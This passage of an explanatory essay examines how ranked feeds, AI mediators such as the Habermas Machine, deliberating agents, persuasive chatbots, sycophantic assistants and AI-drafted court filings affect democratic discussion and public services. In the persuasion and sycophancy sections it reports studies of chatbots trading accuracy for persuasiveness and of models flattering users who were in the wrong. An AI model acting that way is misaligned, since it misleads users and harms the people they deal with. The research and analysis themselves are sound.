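In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted a model to Italians' retweets of politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, then estimated what would have happened if everyone had used a newest-first feed. In every month, the simulated audiences were less segregated and spread their attention over more sources, though they retweeted slightly less. The model takes the posts that politicians and journalists actually wrote as given, so it leaves out any change in what parties write.

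Effects on a whole society could also be smaller than critics fear. American affective polarisation has been rising for about four decades, and the rise began long before social media. In 2017, the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that polarisation had grown fastest among older Americans, who used the internet least. Ranked feeds are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the rise, although they could have added to it. They may also affect older voters indirectly, through politicians who repeat on television what they learned to say online.

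### Five feeds designed to reduce hostility

Even if ranking for engagement does harm, companies might be able to avoid it cheaply. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X. A browser extension changed the users' feeds during the six months around the 2024 presidential election. The five rankings were:

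- *Uprank Bridging*, which moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, which also moved down insults and outrage;
- *Challenging Stereotypes*, which replaced some political posts with ones that defied expectations about Democrats or Republicans;
- *Diverse Approval*, which replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value;
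- *Add News*, which inserted reports from credible and politically varied news organisations.

The researchers preregistered ten main outcomes, three of which changed significantly when they pooled the five rankings. Affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and one component of it, the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties, narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Time spent on the platforms fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, support for political violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news.

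The fall in polarisation would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 51st percentile. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post by the research team, accepts that the change is small. It might also be a fluke. If the rankings had no effect, testing ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold would still give about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. But all five rankings pointed in the same direction, and the effect is close in size to what Piccardi and colleagues found, so it is probably real.

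The effect could be larger if a platform made the change itself. The extension worked only on desktop computers, whereas most people use social media mainly on their phones, and it gave politicians and journalists no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect that both limits reduced the effect. That is plausible, but politicians might also learn to write equally misleading posts that a classifier rates as compassionate.

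The loss of time on Facebook was small in this experiment, but 22 seconds is about 1% of the total for someone who spends half an hour a day there, and a company that depends on advertising would notice a 1% loss. *Add News* reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations but also worsened users' experiences by 0.068. The best compromise may have been *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, which reduced polarisation by 0.042 without significantly worsening experiences.

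The extra time on X is the most surprising result. If rankings that reduce hostility also hold people's attention longer, X's usual ranking was not the best available even for keeping people on the site. Some of its hostility would then be a harm from incompetence, which a better engagement system would reduce. On Facebook and Reddit, where time fell, there seems to have been a trade-off between reducing hostility and holding attention. The experiment therefore shows that companies can reduce polarisation a little with little loss of engagement. Nobody has measured how much harm their rankings have done to public debate, so the experiment does not show that they could undo it as easily.

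### Which findings pass the three tests?

The opening tests were whether a system met its stated objective, whether that success caused the harm, and which value suffered. The hostile political tweets that Milli and colleagues found come closest to passing all three. Twitter's ranking increased the time people spent there, partly by selecting tweets likely to provoke a reaction. This harmed deliberation. It also worked slightly against the users' own purpose, even if it served the company, since they did not value the political tweets it chose. But the harm that Milli and colleagues measured was a change in feeling just after reading a tweet, and it may not last.

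The conservative shift on X passes the first test, because turning the algorithm on raised engagement. Whether it passes the second is doubtful, because Musk's influence remains a possible cause. People will disagree about the third, since a move to the right or left is not in itself a harm to democracy. A less partisan complaint is that posts from news organisations made up 11% of the ranked feed, compared with 27% of the newest-first feed. This could weaken the press as an institution, but the experiment did not test that.

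Piccardi et al. and Stray et al. tested remedies and found that a different feed can make people slightly warmer towards their opponents. These results do not establish that engagement ranking made people colder in the first place.

Facebook's 2018 change is harder to classify because the answer depends on what its objective was. If the objective was to produce meaningful conversations, a ranking that rewarded quarrels exploited a loophole, as the boat-racing program did. If the objective was the point total, quarrels were a way of achieving it, and Zuckerberg's reported reluctance to give up points suggests that the total had become the goal in practice. The evidence that the ranking changed politics comes mostly from the parties themselves. If it did change politics, that would be the most serious harm in these cases, because a party that builds its campaign around attacks changes what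 voters hear, including those who have never used Facebook.

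## AI that mediates, persuades or agrees in political discussion

Ranked feeds affect which political posts people read. Systems built on language models can also take part in the discussion by writing a statement for a group to agree on, arguing for one side, or assuring people that they are right.

Deliberation has a *product*, the decision or shared statement at the end, and a *process*, in which people answer one another. Suppose five neighbours disagree about closing their street to through traffic. A father wants it closed all day, but a shopkeeper tells him that her deliveries come at eight, and he has to reply. The neighbours settle on closing it from nine in the morning. An AI system could write the same agreement from five short notes, but then the father would never have to answer the shopkeeper.

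How much is lost depends on what deliberation is for. People who value it only for the decisions it produces may be content with the notes. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a different view, that good decisions come partly from public debate itself, not only from adding up what people want. Some philosophers go further and hold that people who impose a rule on each other owe each other reasons for it, however good the rule is.

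Some AI systems are meant to support deliberation, including mediators, tools that summarise public comments, and agents that speak for people. If they produce agreement but people stop answering one another, they may succeed at their task while undermining the deliberation it was meant to support. Persuasive chatbots and agreeable assistants are meant to change opinions or satisfy users, so they could damage deliberation without defeating their own purpose.

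### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on small groups, usually of five, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

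1. Each person privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, judging by what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, to choose which drafts to show.
5. The group ranks the drafts it sees, and each person privately criticises the winner.
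6. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group votes again.

Suppose the drafts in step 3 propose lowering the age for all elections (A), trying it in local elections (L), or keeping it at 18 (K). The model predicts that two people prefer A to L to K, two prefer K to L to A, and the fifth prefers L to A to K. L beats A by three votes to two and beats K by the same margin, so L wins, although it is only one person's first choice. The voting rule also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. In the researchers' tests, this simulated election increased people's endorsement more than any other part of the system.

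### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. One member of each group acted as the mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators.

The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one (80% to 20%) scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

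Agreement did not change among 372 other people who only read and rated each other's opinions. But these people read five paragraphs rather than having a conversation, so this result does not show that the machine works better than a discussion. Opinions also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the procedure may matter more than the AI.

Tessler and colleagues estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements, equal to the minority's average share of a group, and 36% after the criticisms. One might have expected a system that maximises endorsement to side with the majority. Participants' own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

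The researchers repeated the procedure in 2023 with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population, who met online for three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions about Brexit did not change. Citizens' assemblies normally hear from experts, but this one did not, and the machine does not check facts, so if a group starts with a false belief about crime, its agreed statement may repeat it.

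### Endorsement without an answer

Participants in these experiments never spoke to one another. The father could endorse a statement about the street because it protects children, and the shopkeeper could endorse it because it protects her deliveries, without either accepting the other's reason. Mutual justification would require them to give each other reasons and respond to objections, which endorsing a text does not.

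*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related objection from the scholar Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with "communicative autonomy", roughly people's freedom to work out their views by talking to each other. Volpe adds that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* likewise argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation.

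The machine preserves some of the process of deliberation. Its statements can include other people's reasons, and participants' criticisms are a kind of reply, although they go to the machine. Writing in private keeps a confident speaker from dominating and lets people admit to unpopular views. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, add that a statement of common ground can record what a group still disagrees about. They accept that people who never meet may not develop trust or empathy, and that a policy may be harder to carry out without trust.

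The stronger argument for such tools is that they could let far more people take part. If 1,000 residents each wrote 65 words, the average in the 2024 experiments, reading every opinion would take more than four hours. A citizens' assembly avoids this by admitting only a few people. Almost everyone else would realistically have no deliberation at all, and an exchange through a machine may well be better than that. The argument is much weaker if a council short of money uses the machine to replace an assembly that would otherwise have met.

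AI can also help people talk to each other. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages during online arguments about politics. Users could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. Their partners rated the conversations as better, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views, but nobody's policy positions changed.

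### Summaries of public comments

Governments have begun to use digital tools to handle large public discussions. Washington, D.C. adopted the platform Deliberation.io in 2025. An older platform, Pol.is, asks people to vote on short statements and groups those who vote alike. Language models can go further by summarising what people write in their own words. A council that receives a very large number of AI-written comments may feel it has to use such models.

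Suppose 3,000 people comment on a new bus route, and one of them explains that drivers cannot see children at the crossing beside the proposed stop. A summary might read "residents raised concerns about safety". This is accurate, but an official who reads only the summary will not learn which crossing is dangerous. A count of opinions has the same fault, because the value of this comment does not depend on how many people made it.

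Such a summary is also hard to check. Tessler and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that it is already hard to tell whether a statement combining 1,000 opinions includes some the model invented. They also warn that maximising endorsement in a very large group could produce short, bland statements. Almost everyone would endorse "we want safe, affordable and reliable buses", but it would not help anyone plan a route, so endorsement would be a poor proxy for common ground in that case.

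One proposal would divide 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten. An AI system would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for the whole group. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, which would make errors easier to find. But a view held by one person at every table, or 100 people in all, could disappear in the first round unless the system keeps giving minorities due weight.

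Reber (2025) points out in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* that researchers know much better how to evaluate a translation than a synthesis of a political debate. He describes many of the new tools as "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools". Such surveys can be very useful to a council, as long as it does not treat them as a substitute for residents hearing each other.

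### Agents that deliberate for people

*Habermolt* (2026) argues that human attention remains the limit on AI-mediated discussion. AI makes the mediator faster, but even with an excellent mediator, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. One way around this is to give each person an AI agent that takes part on their behalf.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) first ran 1,000 discussions in which AI agents represented simulated people and wrote an AI policy together. The agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers then had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities instead, so that more money for one meant less for another.

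Each AI agent's influence was measured by how closely the group's final budget matched the one wanted by the person it represented. If a person wants shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% and the group chooses 25% for each, then 20% of the budget is not where that person wanted it, and the match is 80%. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. They also had more influence if they spoke later or used Claude Opus 5 instead of one of the other four models. People who knew how to instruct an agent, or could pay for a better one, might therefore gain influence without having better reasons.

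In another experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of taking part in setting a budget. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. They considered the agents about as fair as speaking for themselves, though one participant felt that their agent "was steamrolled".

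The participants who spoke for themselves talked with four AI agents rather than other people, so the experiment did not compare agents with ordinary human discussion. Participants split evenly when Anthis and colleagues asked them to imagine that comparison. They changed their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after speaking for themselves and 13.9 after an agent spoke for them. People therefore still reconsidered when an agent spoke for them, although some of the change in both cases may come from answering the same question twice.

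Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to extend human participation, not replace it. Agents might make most sense where people could not take part anyway, such as in discussions that rely on confidential information. Sending an agent seems a much worse idea for a local question like the closed street, where the neighbours have to live with each other afterwards.

### Who would stay away

A tool meant to include more people in political discussion fails if it discourages them from taking part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) gave 1,850 Germans short descriptions of tasks in running a public discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. Each person read six descriptions, with each task randomly assigned to a human or AI.

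People were less interested in taking part when AI did the task, by 0.30 points. That is about 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the median to about the 44th percentile. They also expected the discussion to be of lower quality. They particularly disliked AI that summarised content or combined opinions, as the Habermas Machine does, but had no such objection to AI fact-checking.

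The people put off were mainly those who saw few benefits or large risks in AI. Those with favourable attitudes showed little or no reluctance. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch describe this as a new divide, distinct from the familiar ones of education or social background. A discussion run by AI may therefore disproportionately attract people who like AI. This could matter little for a debate about bus stops, but it could badly distort a debate about AI policy, which is what Anthis and colleagues hope to use their agents for.

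The respondents in the German experiment only read descriptions, and people who try an AI mediator may like it, as many users of the Habermas Machine did. But those users had already agreed to take part in a study. Most people invited to a public discussion must decide whether to join before they have tried the mediator, so the German experiment is probably a better guide to who would come.

### Chatbots built to persuade

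In the largest persuasion experiments, chatbots had a different objective, which was to move people towards a particular political position. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes how 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the model's assigned position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

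Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by one. A month later, more than a third of the effect of one model's conversations remained. Several things affected how persuasive a model was:

- *Instructions.* Telling models to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible.
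- *Further training.* The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best, and used its choice at every turn. This added 2.3 points for open models, whose workings anyone can download and modify.
- *Size.* A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points.
- *Personal information.* Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

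The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points. Conversations using that combination contained about 22 checkable claims, of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate. The average conversation contained about six checkable claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

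Making more claims made the models more persuasive, but models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. The errors themselves do not seem to have added to the persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it produced more inaccurate claims but was not detectably more persuasive. This closely resembles the problem of omitted attributes, since the objective was persuasion and did not include accuracy, which fell as a side effect.

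Telling models to use facts and evidence worked better than telling them to use stories or moral appeals, which is somewhat reassuring. One-sided argument can serve deliberation when the other side gets to reply, as in a courtroom, but these participants heard only one side, from a system that would not change its position whatever they answered. Few of them could have checked 22 claims in a conversation of about nine minutes.

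Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would hold such long political conversations with a chatbot outside a paid study. Their experiments show what a campaign could do with a willing audience, but not what ordinary assistants do without instructions to persuade. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a later comparison with human persuaders, including elite debaters, four of them world champions.

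### Assistants that agree too readily

Unlike a persuasive chatbot, which tries to change a user's mind, an overly agreeable one makes the user more confident in what they already believe. Researchers call this excessive agreement *sycophancy*. It may come partly from training, because developers often treat user approval as a proxy for good advice, asking people to rate a model's answers and then training the model to produce answers that rate highly.

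Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, yet the models approved of what the writer had done in 51% of cases on average. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of someone who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model's reply called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

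The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either an agreeable model or a more critical one. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the agreeable model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In one of the other experiments, telling people that the advice came from a human rather than AI made no detectable difference.

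Both groups in the realistic experiment talked to a model. Without a third group that talked to nobody, the experiment cannot show whether the agreeable model made people more stubborn or the critical one made them more willing to apologise. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), suggests that the groups may have differed because the agreeable model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

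People nevertheless trusted the agreeable model more, rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. They did not notice its bias, since they considered both kinds of model equally objective. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training on users' ratings could encourage sycophancy and that companies have little reason to prevent it. The researchers instructed their models to agree or disagree, so the experiments show the effects of sycophancy and why ratings might reward it, but do not measure how much sycophancy results from training.

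An assistant that praises a user's bad behaviour in a quarrel has met its objective if that objective is user approval, but not if it is good advice. Asking the user would not reveal a problem, because the user is satisfied. Much of the harm falls on the other person, who does not get an apology and never rates the answer.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) extends the worry to politics and warns of "manufactured consensus". That phrase better describes a chatbot that pushes everyone towards one opinion than one that agrees with each user. If the father and the shopkeeper each asked an agreeable assistant about the street, they might both come to the meeting more certain and less willing to compromise. This is a guess, because the experiments dealt with personal quarrels, but deliberation, like settling a quarrel, requires people to consider that they may be wrong.

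A less agreeable assistant seems fairly easy to build. The Stanford team found that making a model begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. But a company that did this might get lower ratings from its users.

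## AI assistants and institutions that depend on effort

People also use assistants to deal with the state, for example to understand a benefit rule, draft an appeal or fill in a form. Public offices have usually planned for the number of people willing to do these things unaided, which is often much smaller than the number entitled to do them.

Scholars call the difficulty of dealing with the state *administrative burden*. In 2015, Donald Moynihan, Pamela Herd and Hope Harvey divided it into learning costs, compliance costs and psychological costs. A woman who loses her job has to find out which benefit she can claim, collect payslips to prove she is eligible, and perhaps endure the shame of asking. Schmitz and colleagues point out that AI can reduce all three, and requests tend to rise when the burden falls. In Boston, reports of local problems rose by 33% after the city introduced an app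 for making them.

### A queue of people with good claims

Suppose 5,000 people a year become eligible for a refund. The benefit of filing is spread evenly among them from 0 to 100 euros, and each person files only if it outweighs the time and trouble. If that effort is equivalent to losing 80 euros, 1,000 people file, which is as many claims as the office has staff to answer in a year. Then an assistant reduces the effort to the equivalent of 20 euros, and 4,000 people file.

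The assistant has served each claimant well. A man owed 50 euros used to go without, and now he expects a net gain of 30 euros. But the office can still answer only 1,000 claims a year, so 3,000 are waiting at the end of the first year and 9,000 at the end of the third. If the office took claims in order, a new one would take nine years. Many people would give up long before that, so waiting would replace paperwork as the limit on claims.

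The assistant could leave people who would have filed anyway worse off while still helping people who previously wouldn't have. A woman owed 95 euros used to spend 80 euros' worth of effort and get her money within the year. She now saves 60 euros' worth of effort but may wait years. A man owed 50 euros used to get nothing, so even a late payment may be an improvement for him.

A fee of 60 euros would bring the total cost back to 80 euros and the number of claims back to 1,000, if everyone could pay. If one person in five could not, 200 of the 1,000 people owed the most would be unable to claim. But unlike the old paperwork, the fee would raise 48,000 euros from the other 800, which the office could spend on staff.

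### The evidence for flooding

Schmitz and colleagues call such surges *agentic flooding*. They use the term when AI agents cause a rise in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service. To find possible cases, they searched 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as health, tax and the courts. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services to investigate. Language models then researched almost all of these over several rounds, and a human reviewer made the final decisions. A case had to meet three conditions:

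- AI could plausibly have made requests to the service cheaper.
- Demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation.
- The government or a reputable outside source had linked the change to AI.

The 84 cases that passed came from 11 jurisdictions. Government officials linked the surge to AI in 58 cases (69%), and only outside sources did so in the other 26. In 87% of cases, AI mainly wrote text and people handled the rest of the process. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, and both changes occurred in 42.

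Schmitz and colleagues argue that any explanation other than AI would require many officials to have been independently mistaken about its role. But officials in different places may have read the same news about AI, and an agency with a backlog may prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own delays. The researchers found yearly volumes for only 25 cases, and some of those surges began before ChatGPT. They cannot establish cause or say how common flooding is. They may also have missed cases, because officials can recognise a chatbot's style in a long letter but not in a form with ten short boxes.

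In 2025, the Australian government considered reintroducing fees for freedom-of-information requests, which people use to ask for official documents, and cited a wave of AI-generated requests. Opposition politicians called its changes undemocratic. A government that would rather not release documents benefits from fewer requests, whether people or AI wrote them, so its claim about AI-generated requests needs independent evidence.

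### Germany's social courts

More detailed evidence comes from Germany's social courts, which settle disputes about welfare benefits, pensions and health insurance. Claimants normally pay no court fees and do not need a lawyer. Schmitz and colleagues report that some of these courts largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in caseload in 2025. However, according to *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), by the judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, that figure is the rise in urgent applications in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. An urgent application asks for a quick provisional ruling, for example when someone's benefit has stopped and the rent is due. Ordinary claims in the state rose by only 9%, to 66,308, which was still below the 89,384 recorded in 2018, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026).

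Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) reports that urgent applications to the court rose from 705 to 1,080, with the surge starting in the second half of the year. The court thinks AI was largely responsible. Many of the applicants had no lawyer, and some used AI to overcome a language barrier or because they could not find a specialist lawyer. According to a question in the German parliament, the country has about 1,600 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,300 in employment law.

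Other causes are plausible too. In the state of Hesse, social court cases rose by almost 20% in 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were 46% higher than a year earlier. The foreword to the Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026) attributes the rise to a weak economy and higher living costs, and treats AI mainly as a reason why each case takes more work. Sell (2026), in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*, reports that urgent applications against jobcentres, which pay basic income support, were 125% higher nationwide from January to July 2026 than in the same months of 2025. An advocate he quotes says jobcentres have become much harsher. Harsher decisions and AI could both be contributing, since a harsh decision gives someone a reason to go to court and a chatbot makes it easier to do so.

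Some of the extra work comes from bad assistance. The judges' association says that chatbots sometimes advise people to file an urgent application when they should first have applied to the jobcentre. Judges in Hesse have to read very long filings that often contain false facts or faulty citations. When they ask a question, they may get another long AI-generated answer. As with Wiltshire's complaint letters, a better assistant would make fewer of these errors but would probably lead more people to go to court.

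There is little evidence so far that claimants are waiting longer. Ordinary claims took an average of 20.7 months in Hesse in 2025, up from 20, but the average in Duisburg fell from 14.8 months to 13.65. Courts deal with urgent applications first, so people with ordinary claims will probably wait longer if the surge continues. The president of the Federal Social Court warned in an interview that AI-driven urgent applications could bring the courts to a standstill (Rath 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*).

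### What a letter tells its reader

When a request takes less effort to make, an institution also learns less from receiving it. In the refund example, the office used to know that every claim it received was worth at least 80 euros, and the average was 90. Once filing costs only 20 euros, the average falls to 60. If the office then picks 1,000 claims at random, the same staff deliver 60,000 euros to claimants instead of 90,000.

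Politicians also use effort as evidence. When a constituent spends an evening writing about a hospital closure, her letter shows both her opinion and how much she cares. A letter that a chatbot wrote for her in a minute shows much less about how much she cares, and the politician may not be able to tell the two kinds apart. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and others by an early language model. Legislators answered about 17% of the students' emails and 15% of the model's.

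The same problem affects public comments on regulations. American agencies generally have to invite comments before they issue a rule and respond to the significant points. Caputo (2026) notes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that changing one number in an air-quality standard took three years and required processing 700,000 comments.

Mass commenting predates language models. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student who used automated software. Language models let honest campaigns produce huge numbers of comments too.

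An agency is not supposed to count public comments as votes, so it can group 10,000 identical letters and answer their argument once. Language models make this harder because they can word every letter differently. But if each supporter tells the model about her own experience, the letters may contain more useful facts than form letters did. Officials lose the most when they use the number of letters to measure public feeling, and the least when they are looking for evidence.

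### Citizens' initiatives

Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, makes a related argument about citizens' initiatives, in which people draft a law, collect enough signatures and put it to a public vote. The work involved used to filter out some proposals, because a group needed lawyers to write a text that would survive in court and many volunteers to collect hundreds of thousands of signatures. Language models can now draft the text in seconds, and campaign software can send volunteers to the streets where likely supporters live.

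Altman, a political scientist, regards initiatives as a "safety valve" that lets people act on a grievance between elections. He argues that they have this effect only if people hear competing arguments, civil society groups are strong, and the public trusts the process. AI could weaken all of these by letting a campaign move faster than unions or charities can respond. He fears a "permanent plebiscite", in which people vote constantly with little debate. He hopes instead for "augmented deliberation", in which AI helps people reason about the choice.

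Much of what Altman fears is misuse, such as invented supporters and faked recordings, but AI could also cause harm if every campaign were honest. Suppose voters are willing to spend an hour studying their ballot. If it has four initiatives, they can spend 15 minutes on each. If AI helps 20 groups succeed in getting their initiatives on the ballot, voters can spend only three minutes on each.

Altman offers little evidence that this is happening. Governments, not citizens with AI, organised the rushed votes he cites in Hungary in 2025 and Qatar in 2024. He also expects personalised messages to be vastly more effective than broadcast ones, but tailoring added very little in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

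The signature filter may also last longer than the legal one. Switzerland requires 100,000 signatures within 18 months, and each must still come from a real voter, however quickly a machine drafted the proposal. Campaigns with money could already get through this filter by paying people to collect signatures, as they have long done in California. Altman proposes a compulsory cooling-off period between when an initiative qualifies and when it is voted on. This would give opponents time to organise, but voters might still face 20 questions on the same day.

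### Were the old barriers fair?

There is a strong case for welcoming an increase in AI-assisted claims. The refund office coped only because 4,000 of the 5,000 people it owed money did not ask for it. According to Schmitz and colleagues, some governments knowingly tolerate, or even deliberately maintain, burdens that keep people from claiming. In Germany, about a third of completed court claims against jobcentres in 2025 led to at least a partial correction of the decision. Officials' errors or omissions were decisive in half of the successful objections that people made before going to court. If AI helps more people challenge such errors, those people gain money and jobcentres have to account for their decisions.

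The old barriers were also a poor way to find the people who most needed help. A retired lawyer can write an appeal in half an hour, while someone who works nights and reads German badly might need a week. Effort shows how much people care only if the task is about equally hard for all of them. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found in 2019 that when the US government closed local social security offices, the number of people receiving disability benefits nearby fell by 16%. The effect was especially large for people with little education and low earnings.

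Burdens sometimes select the right people. In an Indonesian experiment published in 2016, Vivi Alatas and colleagues found that making households apply for aid directed it to poorer people than automatic screening did, because richer households often did not bother to apply. A small burden might therefore be useful if it is about equally hard for everyone and officials check whom it deters, but German court procedure was not designed to screen people this way.

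How serious the harm looks depends on the baseline. The assistant has caused a backlog compared with the office as it was, but compared with an office able to pay everyone it owes, it has revealed how many people were not being paid. The second comparison seems fairer for refunds and benefits, since people have a right to them, though the queue is just as long and some of the new claims will be hopeless. It is less helpful for initiatives, because a government can hire more clerks but cannot give voters more time.

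### Fees, identity checks, staff and AI

Governments explicitly responded to AI in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, usually with small measures such as guidance. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases and made access harder in 14. The main options differ in how quickly they work and whom they burden:

| Response | Speed | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Fast where the law allows them | Deter poor people with good claims as well as people with weak ones |
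| Identity checks | Fast where a digital identity system exists, otherwise slow | Affect most people little, but can exclude those without documents or devices |
| More staff | Slow, because agencies need money and trained people | Serve everyone without a new barrier |
| AI processing | Fairly fast for single tasks, slow for whole decisions | Can shorten everyone's wait, but may mishandle unusual cases |

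In Germany, the states of Saxony and Hesse proposed a fee for the social courts, and a welfare association objected (Deutschlandfunk, *Immer mehr KI-Klagen an Sozialgerichten*, 2026). On 19 November, the state justice ministers set up a working group that will consider a small charge for urgent applications and report by spring 2027 (Krempl, *Herbsttreffen*, 2026).

The Hessian court's report defends fees by arguing that people now pursue even hopeless claims because they risk nothing. It notes that other German courts charge fees and give legal aid to people who cannot pay. Fees would also raise lawyers' pay in these cases, so more lawyers might take them and talk clients out of weak claims. But many urgent applicants are in court because they have no money. The fee will deter few of them if legal aid exempts them, and otherwise it will deter the people the courts most need to protect. Legal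 aid also requires a separate application, which a chatbot can fill in.

A narrower charge might be fairer. *Den Rechtsstaat nicht nur KI-fähig, sondern auch KI-fest machen!* (Reeßing, 2026) sets out a judges' proposal to let family courts demand advance payment for applications that merely repeat earlier ones the court has properly dealt with. The requirement would not apply to first applications.

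Identity checks would stop one person from filing 1,000 requests under false names and would let institutions limit how many each person files. They would not stop the 4,000 people in the refund example, who are all real and each file once. Neither fees nor identity checks would shorten a 300-page filing.

More staff would help with both the number and the length of submissions, but the refund office would need four times its present capacity to answer everyone. Hesse's social courts had 82 posts for judges in 2025, the same as the year before, and the state had recently discussed cutting posts because cases had been falling. If the state now decides to hire more judges, it will still have to find them.

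AI could help existing staff work faster. The Hessian report suggests using it to check citations, extract the main facts from long filings and examine applicants' income and assets, while judges still decide the cases. Checking whether a cited ruling exists seems fairly safe, because a clerk can confirm the result. Reducing 300 pages to one is riskier, for the same reason that summarising public comments is.

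Schmitz and colleagues think these measures will probably prevent most services from collapsing. They worry more that governments will wait until a surge arrives and then choose fees, because nothing else works quickly enough. They recommend that governments find out now which services are most exposed, plan identity systems for them, and settle which responses the law allows.

Changing how people apply could reduce the courts' work without turning anyone away. The judges' association that reported the 55% figure wants people to get help with applying online instead of facing new barriers. Frankfurt's social court is testing a version of this, in which people without a lawyer can apply to a court employee by video. The employee can ask whether they have applied to the jobcentre yet, and can write a one-page application where a chatbot might have written twenty pages.

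## Useful answers and the decline of the skills and sources behind them

Suppose a resident wants to know why her council is closing the library. She used to read the local newspaper's report, and her visit earned the paper a little advertising money. Now a chatbot draws on the same report to give her an accurate answer in seconds, which saves her time but loses the paper a reader. If enough residents do this, the paper may stop sending a reporter to council meetings, and the chatbot will have no report to draw on.

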